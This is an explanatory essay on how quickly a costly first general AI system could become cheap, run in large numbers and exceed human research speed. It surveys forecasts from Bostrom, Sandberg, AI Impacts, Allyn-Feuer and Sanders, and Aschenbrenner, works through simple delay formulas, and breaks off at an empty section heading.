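# How long an expensive first general AI would take to become cheap and far better than people

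## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Most forecasts about AGI concern the year it will arrive, while a smaller body of argument concerns the years after that. The first such system, here called the *first general system*, might need a whole supercomputer to run. It could then take time before ordinary employers could afford one, large numbers could run at once, and such systems could do far more than people can. Estimates of that time range from zero to more than a decade.

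The interval matters because it is the time everyone else has to adjust. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) compares a first system that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. The slow case could easily arise if the machine were extremely expensive and its owners moved slowly, and the fast case if the software were open source and ran on ordinary hardware. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed to another benefit of a high price in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). While the systems cost more than the people they could replace, researchers could study them for safety and world leaders could see them at work before they transformed anything.

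The question is what happens after a first general system exists. Its arrival date matters only indirectly, because a later system would have better chips to run on. Loosemore and Goertzel likewise start their "intelligence explosion" when a sufficiently qualified AI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory", and they set aside the long dispute over whether and when that will happen. They also define *far above human level* as making discoveries at 100 to 1,000 times the human rate. At the top of that range, a thousand years of progress in science and technology would take one year.

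### Dating AI by the brain

Forecasters used to estimate the computing power of the human brain and then work out when computers would reach it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied about 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated only 10¹⁴, by working out how much computing it takes to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would pass the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get exclusive use of machines that powerful.

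The hardware arrived roughly on schedule. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at below 50%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for a single H100, the Nvidia chip now commonly used as a unit of AI computing. That is about 20 times Moravec's figure for a brain, though the two kinds of "operation" are only loosely comparable.

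*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out the general form of the argument: processing power beyond the brain's becomes cheap within several decades, the software follows within two decades of that, and so human-level AI probably arrives before 2060. The step from hardware to software was the weak point, and critics mostly attacked it, as Sandberg noted in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He and Shulman cared more about what the order of events would imply. If the methods are known before the computing is cheap, the first system is hardware-limited and starts out scarce, whereas a software-limited system arrives when there is computing to spare.

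Once a general system exists, its owners know how many chips it uses and what they pay for them, so nobody has to estimate its computing needs from the brain's neurons. The remaining question is how fast that cost falls.

### Four quantities

*Training compute* is the total number of calculations used to create a model, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 chip working at its full rated speed would need 8,000 years to do that many calculations, but developers use very many chips at once and finish in months. They pay for training once per model, because a finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. They have to pay again if they change the design and need to retrain.

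*Running cost*, also called inference cost, is the cost of having the finished model do a given amount of work, and it recurs with every job. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists current prices of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. At those prices, a job in which the model reads 500,000 tokens and writes 100,000 costs $8. The price a customer pays only approximates the true running cost because it includes any margin the seller takes. Anthropic also sells a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price, so the same work can cost more on a faster system.

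*Price-performance* is the number of calculations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, which works out to about 76 billion calculations per second per dollar. Doubling a chip's speed at the same price, or halving its price at the same speed, doubles the figure.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little computing a given level of ability needs. It improves when people find better methods, even if the chips stay the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, a public contest, people train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100 chips as fast as they can. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the contest's 77 records and found that the time had fallen from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold gain on the same hardware. Part of the gain came from code that keeps the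 chips busier, which isn't quite the same as needing fewer calculations. METR also cautioned that a model of 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) probably behaves very differently from one of 100 billion or more.

Gains in price-performance and algorithmic efficiency multiply. If a dollar buys twice as much computing and a job needs half as much computing, the job costs a quarter of what it did.

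### The delay formula

Suppose the cost of some fixed ability falls by the same factor every year. Then

**delay in years = log(starting cost ÷ target cost) ÷ log(yearly factor of cost decline)**

If a system costs $10,000 for an hour of work and becomes widely useful at $10, its cost has to fall a thousandfold. If the cost halves every two years, the yearly factor is the square root of 2, about 1.41, and the formula gives about 20 years, because a thousandfold fall is almost exactly ten halvings. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the answer is 3 years.

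The formula can be applied in hindsight to the cost of training GPT-2, an early language model. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training it in 2019, and seven years later he could beat its score for about $73. That is roughly 600 times less, so the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. With $43,000, $73 and 2.5 as inputs, the formula gives seven years. GPT-2 is a small model and these are training costs, so the cost of running a general system may not fall at the same rate, but 2.5 is a useful middle value.

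| Fall in hourly cost | Halving every two years | 2.5 times a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $150 | 12 years | 4.6 years | 1.8 years |
| $10,000 to $10 | 20 years | 7.5 years | 3 years |
| $100,000 to $10 | 27 years | 10 years | 4 years |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the starting price, so a wrong guess about that price matters much less than a wrong guess about how fast costs fall. Getting the price wrong by a factor of ten changes the answer by one year if costs fall tenfold annually, and by a little under seven years if they halve every two years. Moving from the left column to the right cuts every answer by more than four-fifths. If the system's cost starts at or below the target, the logarithm is zero or negative and there is no delay.

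Gains from hardware and methods multiply here too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, hardware alone would take about 17 years to cut costs a thousandfold. If better methods also halved the necessary computing every year (a round number for illustration), the same fall would take a little over 6 years.

The formula assumes a steady decline, but real declines are uneven. Epoch AI found that price-performance hardly moved from 2023 to mid-2024, then grew by a factor of about two per year as a new generation of chips came to dominate sales. Such unevenness mostly averages out over a 20-year delay, but it could change the answer by half if the delay is only two years.

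### Three delays

There are at least three delays between a first general system and a transformed world, and they can differ in length, although people often speak of them as one.

**Price.** This delay ends when one copy costs no more than a skilled worker for the same work. The comparison has to use the cost per hour of human work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord defines an AI agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task divided by the time the task takes a person, using tasks of the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A machine that costs $10,000 an hour to run but does 100 hours of human work in that time costs $100 per hour of human work.

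Ord puts the cost of a human software engineer at about $120 an hour, and METR (2026), in a later note on the speedrun, uses $150. Either is a far easier target for AI to beat than $10 an hour, which would also undercut a good deal of ordinary labour. There may also be no single point at which AI becomes cheaper than people. METR compared what people and AI agents achieve on the speedrun for the same money, counting experiments as well as labour. A 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human work. The agents achieved more on small budgets but then ran out of improvements they could find, so people became better value somewhere between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. Those agents are not general systems in the sense used here, but a first general system could still be cheaper than a person for a week-long project and more expensive for a year-long one.

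**Numbers.** This delay ends when millions of copies can run at once. The number that can run is the computing available divided by the computing each copy uses. Karpathy spent $73 on about three hours of eight H100s, or about $3 per chip-hour. At that rate, $10,000 an hour rents about 3,300 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 16 million H100s. All of it together could run about 4,800 copies of a system that costs $10,000 an hour.

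Whether a lower price also lets more copies run at once depends on why the price fell. If better methods let one copy run on 3 chips instead of 3,300, each copy becomes cheaper and the same stock of chips could run about 5 million copies. A chip seller that cuts its margin also makes each copy cheaper, but doesn't increase the number of chips available.

The price delay can be zero even when the numbers delay lasts years. A first general system might need 50 H100s per copy and work at human speed. (Fifty chips would match Bostrom's higher figure for the brain, but the number is only illustrative.) At $3 a chip-hour, each copy would cost $150 an hour, the same as METR's figure for a person, so it would be affordable from the first day. If its owners controlled a tenth of the world's chips, they could run 32,000 copies. A million copies would take 31 times as much computing. Sales of new AI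 computing have been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the owners' stock grew at that pace, they could run a million copies after nearly four years.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* separates the price of running a model from the number of copies that can run, for the same reason. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. Ord points out that if the model needs 100 times as much computing for each task, it can take on only 1% as many tasks at once, and each may also cost up to 100 times as much. Loosemore and Goertzel considered the physical limits on hardware in 2011. They thought that with a massive effort the world could perhaps build hundreds of top-class supercomputers, but probably not a million of them in a couple of years.

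The last delay, in performance, ends when the systems do research at 100 to 1,000 times the human rate. They could reach that rate through speed, greater numbers or better thinking, but only speed fits the formula neatly. Bostrom described the simplest version, in which the same software runs on ever faster hardware, and called the result "weak superintelligence". If speed doubles every 18 months, a system that starts at human speed reaches 100 times that speed after 10 years and 1,000 times after 15. This assumes that extra computation can make one mind faster, which is harder than using it to run a second mind.

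This delay can also be the shortest of the three. A machine that works at 100 times human speed from the outset and costs $100,000 an hour to run would meet the lower end of the yardstick immediately. But each hour of human-equivalent work would cost $1,000, nearly seven times METR's figure for a person. If costs halve every two years, it would take more than five years for the machine to compete on price, though a government or a very rich company might run one before then.

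The reverse is possible too. Millions of cheap copies might not do research at 1,000 times the human rate, because some work has to happen in sequence, such as finishing one experiment before planning the next. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten. If he was right about people, and the same holds for copies of an AI, the performance delay could last for years after copies became cheap and numerous.

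## The case for a delay of a decade or more

The case for a long delay assumes that researchers work out how to build a general system before the necessary computing is cheap. The first team to succeed would probably own one of the biggest computers in the world, and would succeed when that computer was only just big enough. One copy of the system would take up most of the hardware, and nobody could quickly build another computer of that size. From then on, the price, the number of copies and the speed of each copy would improve only as fast as hardware does.

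The estimate of a decade or more comes from the last step. Most of these writers assume Moore's law, which they use loosely to mean that a dollar buys twice as much computing every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, a hundredfold gain in computing per dollar takes 10 to 13 years, and a thousandfold gain takes 15 to 20.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* gives a rough calculation suggesting that a single human-level AI couldn't avoid the delay by improving its own software. It assumes that about 30,000 people work on understanding intelligence and that together they improve their models at the pace of Moore's law. The AI would add only one worker to that field, and one worker's share of the progress is negligible. It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. The result depends entirely on there being one machine, since 30,000 copies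 would double the field's workforce. The argument therefore holds only if copies are scarce as well as expensive.

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Shulman and Sandberg gave the argument its clearest form at a philosophy of computing conference in Munich in October 2010. As Sandberg explained it in *Why early singularities are softer*, an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the fast hardware available to it, because more hardware can make it think faster or better, or run more copies of it. How suddenly things change after the first system therefore depends on how much hardware is idle when it arrives.

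Sandberg pictured what would happen if hardware were the obstacle to general AI. The first system would run on the future counterpart of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It would have hardly any spare capacity for copies, and growth would at first be only as fast as Moore's law.

If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, computers have far more power than one human-level system needs, an excess Sandberg called a *hardware overhang*. The computers' owners could immediately run many copies of the system, or fast or large versions of it, and the change could be abrupt.

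The two cases tie the length of the delay to the date of arrival. People who are optimistic about software should expect general AI to arrive early and the transition to be gradual, while pessimists should expect a late arrival and a sudden transition. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth singularity (his word for runaway growth in machine intelligence). Someone who thinks general AI is many decades away can't easily cite scarce hardware as a reason to expect a slow transition afterwards.

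Shulman and Sandberg did not claim that the hardware-limited case was more likely, and their evidence suggests it is less likely. Sandberg reported that better hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that hardware and AI performance were only weakly linked in many fields. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He took this as a sign that rare ideas and slow experiments were holding AI back. If so, his argument implies that the transition will come late and suddenly.

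He thought that outcome was dangerous because societies would be unprepared and there would be little time to make the systems docile. As a remedy, he considered removing the software obstacles early, while hardware was still scarce, but he presumed this would be very hard. He also considered deliberately slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want to.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the effect of spare hardware. It defines "physical headroom" as the computing power that existing infrastructure can supply when the software for a general system is ready, divided by the computing power that system needs. In its scenarios, a headroom of 8 keeps the infrastructure ahead of the software all the way to superintelligence. With a headroom of 2, the first general system arrives on time, but a hardware shortage lengthens the step from there to superintelligence.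 With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough hardware even for the first system, and both milestones arrive late.

The wait then follows from the delay formula. Call the headroom *F*, and let *Q* be the number of times more computing a superintelligence needs than the first general system. If hardware is the only thing missing,

**delay in years = log(Q ÷ F) ÷ log(yearly growth in computing)**

If *Q* is 100, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and *F* is 2, computing has to grow fiftyfold. That takes more than 11 years if computing doubles every two years, but only about 4 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for sales of AI computing. A shortage of hardware therefore implies a delay of a decade only if computing grows slowly or *Q* is large.

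### A machine that is hard to copy

Loosemore and Goertzel considered two cases, one in which the first general AI needs a world-class supercomputer and one in which it needs much less hardware. Their doubt that the world could quickly build a million such supercomputers matters only in the first case.

Copies matter so much to them because people cannot copy a skilled adult. Every generation has to train its experts from scratch, whereas the owners of an AI that had mastered a field could copy it into a whole community of experts as fast as they could find machines to run it. If each copy needs a supercomputer, how fast people build supercomputers limits how fast expert intelligence grows.

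This supports a long delay, but Loosemore and Goertzel did not expect one. They replied that expensive hardware would "only dampen the initial stages" of the explosion. As hardware got cheaper, the number of copies of the AI would grow. Those copies would work on better AI designs, or at least on making faster hardware sooner, which would allow more copies. If the first system needed only modest hardware, they expected the explosion to start at full speed.

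How much this reply shortens the delay depends on how much each doubling speeds up the next, which Loosemore and Goertzel did not specify. Reaching 1,000 times the human level takes about ten doublings. In their fast case, at two months a doubling, that would take 20 months. In their slow case the first doubling takes five years, and if every doubling took that long, all ten would take 50 years. If each took 80% as long as the one before, the ten would take about 22 years, and if each took half as long, just under 10. Even with strong feedback, a slow start would last most of a decade. The five-year figure is only an illustration, though, and Loosemore and Goertzel did not derive it from anything.

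In a response printed with the 2012 version of Loosemore and Goertzel's article, the professional futurist Peter Bishop complained that they never said how fast an "explosion" has to be, and that they assumed, at least early in the article, that the first system would be a single machine. Bishop thought a team of communicating machines just as plausible. That would ease the copying problem, because adding ordinary machines to a collection piece by piece is much easier than building a second one-off supercomputer. The limit would then be the total supply of chips.

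### What researchers guessed in 2012

In 2012 Alexander Kruel emailed AI researchers a set of questions about AI. He asked how much harder it would be, once AI was roughly as good as people at science and engineering, to build one that was substantially better. He also asked for the probability that such a system would improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years. Several of the answers are relevant to how long the delay would be.

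| Respondent | Answer | Delay it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| John Tromp | "A decade or two" to substantially better AI | Performance |
| Peter Gacs | 30 years to substantially better AI | Performance |
| Laurent Orseau | The pace of Moore's law | Performance |
| Eray Ozkural | 20 to 30 times human speed within five years; 10% chance of a thousandfold | Performance, through speed |
| Abram Demski | Almost no chance of massively superhuman ability within five years on fixed hardware; 90% with more | Performance, depending on access to computing |
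| Michael Dyer | Several decades passed between the first mobile phone and billions of users | Price and numbers |
| J. Storrs Hall | Out of reach for a system built in 1970, probably trivial for one built in 2050 | Performance, depending on the price of computing at the start |

The longest estimates depend least on hardware. Tromp, a computer scientist known for counting the legal positions in Go, gave no reason for his estimate of a decade or two. When asked about rapid self-improvement, he said it would require plenty of real-life interaction. He also thought computers would not match people at science in his lifetime, so he expected a transition that was both late and smooth, a combination Sandberg found hard to defend. That position is coherent if experience of the world is the scarce input, since cheap chips don't supply it.

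Gacs, who works on information theory, objected that machines were already far ahead in some areas and would still be behind in others. He said 30 years only in case he had to give a number. Kruel had asked about difficulty, so both men also had to convert difficulty into years themselves.

Orseau, an AI researcher, called his answer a wild guess, but he defended the assumption behind it. He compared the task to improving a working copy of a human brain on a computer. He argued that optimising the software would be very hard, because natural selection would probably have found any easy improvement by now. Progress would then have to come from hardware, which follows Moore's law for as long as the law holds.

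The argument is stronger for a copied brain than for a system that people design, because evolution has been optimising brains for a very long time, while a newly invented AI might still have many easy improvements left to make.

Ozkural, a specialist in parallel computing, extrapolated from the speed his system would gain simply by moving to newer computers. A gain of 20 to 30 times in five years implies that speed doubles every 12 to 14 months, faster than most versions of Moore's law. At that rate, a system that started at human speed would run 100 times as fast in about 7 or 8 years and 1,000 times as fast in 10 to 12. He gave only a 10% chance to a thousandfold gain within five years because he expected other bottlenecks, mostly physical ones.

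The whole case for a long delay depends on the AI being unable to get more processing power, a condition that Demski, then a doctoral student, identified. He saw intelligence as a combination of knowledge and processing power. He expected the AI to keep gaining plenty of knowledge but to run short of processing power, which self-modification wouldn't help with. He put the chance of massively superhuman ability within five years at very near zero if the hardware was fixed. If the AI could copy itself or otherwise get more processing power, he put the chance at 1% within hours, 5% within days and 90% within five years. He also noted that "human-level" might mean the level of a child, in which case he would add 20 years for it to grow up.

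Hall, an independent scientist and author, thought the answer depended entirely on the price of computing when the first general AI appeared. All the computers of 1970 together might barely have run one human-equivalent program, and that program could not have come close to improving itself to a superhuman level. This argument for a delay rests only on limited hardware, and it gets weaker with every year that passes before the first system appears.

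Loosemore, answering the same questions, expected substantially better AI immediately after the first system, since one could at least raise the clock speed. He thought rapid self-improvement was nearly certain unless the system had been built with "dumb techniques". But raising the clock speed requires faster hardware, which would not be available in the hardware-limited case. Kruel wrote to people who were well known, turned up in searches or were recommended, so the replies don't amount to a survey, and the reasons they give are more useful than the numbers.

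### The price of a brain in 2015

The research group AI Impacts reduced the guesswork by estimating how much it would cost to rent hardware as powerful as a brain and when the rent would fall to $100 an hour. The estimate covers only the delay before general AI becomes cheap.

Moving information around is often harder for large computers than doing arithmetic, and the brain also spends a good deal of its energy on it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and computers by communication. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is the number of links in a large network that a computer can follow each second. The brain is itself a network in which neurons signal to each other across synapses, so a rough equivalent is the number of synapses multiplied by how often each one carries a signal:

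**(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals a second ≈ (0.18 to 6.4) × 10¹⁴ TEPS**

Sequoia, then the record holder, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just inside the bottom of that range. A billion TEPS cost about $0.26 an hour in 2015, so matching the brain cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. To reach $100 an hour, the price had to fall 47-fold at the low end and 1,700-fold at the high end. AI Impacts assumed a tenfold fall every four years, or about 1.8-fold a year, for which the delay formula gives 6.7 and 12.9 years. Grace (2015) reported the result as seven to fourteen years in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*.

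The calculation is transparent, but its most important input, the rate of price decline, is weak. Grace called it a "fairly wild guess". AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* explains that the group inferred the rate from the price of arithmetic, which had fallen about tenfold every four years for 25 years. AI Impacts also had to assume that following a link in a network does the same work as a neuron's signal, and that communication between neurons matters most.

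The choice of measure matters even more. The same group's estimate based on arithmetic operations runs from $2 to $700 billion an hour, because published figures for the brain range from 10^13.5 to 10^25 operations a second. If the cost falls tenfold every four years, reaching $100 an hour would take between zero and 39 years. The TEPS range is narrower partly because it is easier to count signals than to estimate the computing behind each one.

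If prices fell tenfold every four years, as in the 2015 projection, matching the brain's communication would cost between about $6 and $210 an hour by the end of 2026. In 2017, AI Impacts converted the brain's TEPS to 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. It allowed a budget of $2.6 million, the cost of paying a person $100 an hour, day and night, for three years. At the H100's 2025 price, hardware that powerful costs from $130,000 to $4.5 million, so most of the range is within that budget. By this measure, a first general system that used hardware as efficiently as the brain would face little or no price delay today. Hall's point applies here too, because the 2015 estimate implies a long delay only for a system built in about 2015.

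### Five orders of magnitude

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the most detailed case for a high starting price in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They estimated that a general system would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run, if anyone knew how to build it. Ari Allyn-Feuer led AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in transistor physics. They wanted to know when AI could do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, including the cost of robot bodies where needed. An expensive superhuman AI could exist for years without meeting that standard.

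The starting price depends on an unusually high estimate of the brain's computation. Earlier analyses estimated around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second by counting each signal at a synapse as roughly one operation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied this by about 1,000 because researchers in one study needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron. They multiplied it by another 100 because a neuron computes whether to fire even when it stays silent. The result was 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would take 100,000 to a million H100s at about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that comes to $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The price would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to reach $25 an hour, and they argued that even a 100,000-fold fall was borderline once training and robots were paid for.

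They did not expect chips to supply most of it. Performance per dollar had risen 2.1-fold between two generations of Nvidia chips about three years apart, or roughly 27% a year. They allowed 15 years of progress before 2043, leaving five years to build factories, and expected performance per dollar to rise 10 to 100 times. If hardware improving at 27% a year were the only source of progress, the delay formula would give 39 to 48 years.

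In Sanders's field, six major improvements to transistors took between about 12 and 40 years to get from first prototype to mass production, so anything that will transform chips within 20 years is probably already in a laboratory. Performance per dollar has grown faster than they assumed, by 49% a year since 2023 on Epoch AI's figures. At that rate it would increase about 400 times in 15 years, still far short of five orders of magnitude.

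The rest has to come from systems that need less computing than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had no firm view on how much less, so they spread their probability evenly over ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more. Combining this with their odds for hardware gives their overall chance of getting below $25 an hour by 2043:

| Operations a second per copy | Probability | Hardware gain needed | Chance of that gain | Contribution |
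|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or fewer | 10% | 10 times | 98% | 9.8% |
| About 10¹⁷ | 10% | 100 times | 48% | 4.8% |
| About 10¹⁸ | 10% | 1,000 times | 8% | 0.8% |
| About 10¹⁹ | 10% | 10,000 times | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | 60% | More than 10,000 times | About 0 | About 0 |

The contributions add up to about 16%, and nearly all of it comes from the first two rows, where a general system needs no more than about a thousandth of a brain's computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise were more than 99% sure that if AI does get as cheap as people by 2043, the reason will be a much smaller need for computing. The 16% assumes that the methods for general AI already exist, so it is the probability that the price delay is over by 2043. It isn't a forecast of how many years the delay lasts, because their framework doesn't include a date for the first system.

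They treated the numbers delay separately, giving a 46% chance that the world could expand chip and power production enough in time. They thought manufacturing would be easy if all the copies together needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, and nearly impossible if the copies needed a billion. Electricity could be the harder limit. A system that needed a million H100s would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour. A hundred million such systems would draw 10¹⁷ watts, about as much power as the sunlight reaching the Earth.

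One critic thought the starting price was far too high, arguing that a general system might run on 32 A100 chips (the generation before the H100). At $0.87 an hour each, they would cost about $28 an hour, which is already close to the target. Sanders answered that nobody could be certain 32 chips would be enough, and that the brain was only a starting point with a "giant confidence interval" around it. That is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves the starting price very uncertain. The two sides' chip counts differ by a factor of thousands, enough to move the price delay from almost nothing to several decades.

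### Where the decade comes from

Only two of these sources calculated a starting price, and both of their answers depend on guesses. AI Impacts guessed the rate of decline, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed the amount of computing needed. Ozkural extrapolated a trend, Tromp and Gacs guessed, and Loosemore and Goertzel gave five years as an example. Shulman and Sandberg gave no number of years, but their reasoning holds up best because it is conditional. If a general system barely fits on the largest machine available, and more computing is the only way to improve it, its progress has to wait for more computing.

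Both conditions are doubtful. A system that barely fits on its builders' hardware leaves no room for copies only if running it takes about as much computing as creating it did. Today's models take far more computing to train than to run, which is the basis for Amodei's estimate of millions of copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a similar argument about automated AI researchers. A system could still need so much computing to run that this surplus disappears, but proponents of a long delay would have to show that with evidence other than the size of the builders' budget.

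Nearly all the long estimates depend on the other condition, that only hardware brings costs down. In Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case, Orseau's and Ozkural's answers and AI Impacts' projection, hardware improves while the software stays the same. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are the main exception, attributing most of the possible savings to software. They also warned that the first general systems might be horribly inefficient, since engineers rarely match what evolution has refined. That would raise the starting price, but costs could also fall faster because later engineers would have more waste to remove.

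Under the delay formula, the starting price that would produce a ten-year delay depends heavily on how fast costs fall. The target here is $150 an hour, METR's figure for a skilled person. If only hardware improves, at 49% a year, costs fall 54-fold in a decade, so a system would have to start at about $8,000 an hour to take ten years to compete. If costs fall 2.5-fold a year, as they did for training GPT-2, it would have to start at about $1.4 million an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range includes prices that high, but the highest price in AI Impacts' estimate from communication is $170,000.

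## The cases for a short delay or none

Some writers accept that the first general system may be expensive but expect its cost to fall within months or a few years. They argue from trends in today's AI that better methods will cut costs faster than better chips will, that investors will spend heavily on hardware, and that the system will work on making itself more efficient. Others, arguing mostly from the human brain, think a well-designed system would need so little hardware that it would be cheap almost from the start.

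### A decade of progress in a year

The best-known forecast of a rapid fall is *From AGI to Superintelligence*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 in his series *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he had a financial interest in the subject.

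Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about 3.2-fold a year, which compounds to about 100,000-fold over a decade. He expected AI systems that could do the work of AI researchers to make that decade of progress in a year or less.

If all of that gain went into making the AI cheaper to run, it would cut even the highest starting price in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate from $2.5 million an hour to $25 within a year. The ordinary trend would also shorten the delay. Better methods alone, improving 3.2-fold a year, would cut costs a thousandfold in six years, or in about four and a half if chips also kept improving at 49% a year. But Aschenbrenner expected developers to spend most of the gain on smarter models, so the price of a copy might fall much less than in these calculations.

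The forecast depends on an enormous number of AI researchers. Aschenbrenner expected tens of millions of AI chips by 2027. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and that the running cost per token would stay roughly the same. On those assumptions, the chips could do the work of perhaps 100 million human researchers. The owners could instead run a million copies at 100 times human speed.

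He therefore did not expect a copy to be expensive even at first. At 100 tokens a minute, a person thinks 6,000 tokens an hour, which would cost $0.24 at the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2's output. At that price, a general system would cost $150 an hour only if it wrote more than 600 times as many tokens as a person thinks. Reading adds to the cost, and some systems write vast amounts to solve one problem, so a high starting price is still possible, but it would have to come from very long reasoning or a much larger model.

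Aschenbrenner thought the most important obstacle was limited computing power for experiments. A million times more research effort wouldn't make progress a million times faster, because the new researchers would share the same chips. But he thought they could use those chips ten times as effectively as people do, and that this would be enough to speed up progress tenfold. They could test ideas on small models, check code exhaustively before running it, and learn to predict which experiments would fail. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10.

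Aschenbrenner considered the best counterargument to be one from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the leading labs produce most of the important advances. Bradbury attributed this to academics' lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know what the labs know. Both explanations fit the facts, so the example doesn't settle how much a large workforce can do with a fixed stock of chips.

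Aschenbrenner also gave dates, with progress speeding up in stages:

| Period | What AI can do | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Most of an engineer's work, with blind spots | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2027/28 | More than 90% of AI research | 3 times or more |
| 2028/29 | All of AI research, leading to superintelligence | 10 times or more |

The hardware has arrived on schedule or early, and Epoch AI estimated that it was already equivalent to 16 million H100s at the end of 2025. The important part of the forecast, a tenfold speed-up, isn't due until 2028 or 2029. Even he thought a year or two could pass between systems that do most of AI research and systems that do all of it, and he considered an overnight transition implausible.

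### Feedback that starts before human level

Carl Shulman, who had described the gradual, hardware-limited case with Sandberg in 2010, explained in a 2023 interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, why he expected a fast transition. He compared how quickly technology improves with how quickly the research effort behind it has to grow. His best example came from an economics paper on computer chips. Over the period it covered, computing per dollar grew a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four. Each doubling of effort therefore produced nearly five doublings of computing per dollar.

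While people do the research, the industry has to hire and train more researchers. If AI does it, twice as much computing can run twice as many AI researchers. The next improvement is harder to find, but much less than twice as hard, so it arrives sooner.

Shulman thought the same applied to software, where the computing needed for a given result was halving about every eight months. He suggested that each doubling of efficiency might take 25% to 35% more effort than the last. If the AI workforce also doubles each time, each doubling takes 63% to 68% as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would then take about two years, compared with nearly seven at a steady eight months each. Shulman thought the doubling time might already be four months or less when broadly human-level AI arrived. Starting from four months, the ten doublings would take about one year.

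This calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that nothing else runs short and that a thousandfold gain is possible at all. Shulman expected other inputs to become bottlenecks eventually and software gains to run out. He also noted that some apparent software progress had depended on more computing power for experiments and larger training runs. Tom Davidson, a researcher Shulman advised, has turned the reasoning into a formal model.

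Shulman expected the feedback to start well before any system matched people at everything, once AI contributed as much to AI research as the human researchers did. Foresight Institute's calculation, in which a single AI adds one worker to a field of 30,000, leaves out the contribution of these earlier systems. If Shulman is right, costs will already be falling unusually fast when the first general system arrives.

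He also expected software to improve first, because a software improvement works immediately on every chip the AI's owners have, while a better chip design takes months to manufacture and doesn't improve older chips. Shulman and Sandberg's gradual transition requires everyone to wait for new hardware, but better software reduces the hardware each copy of the AI needs.

### What investors would pay for

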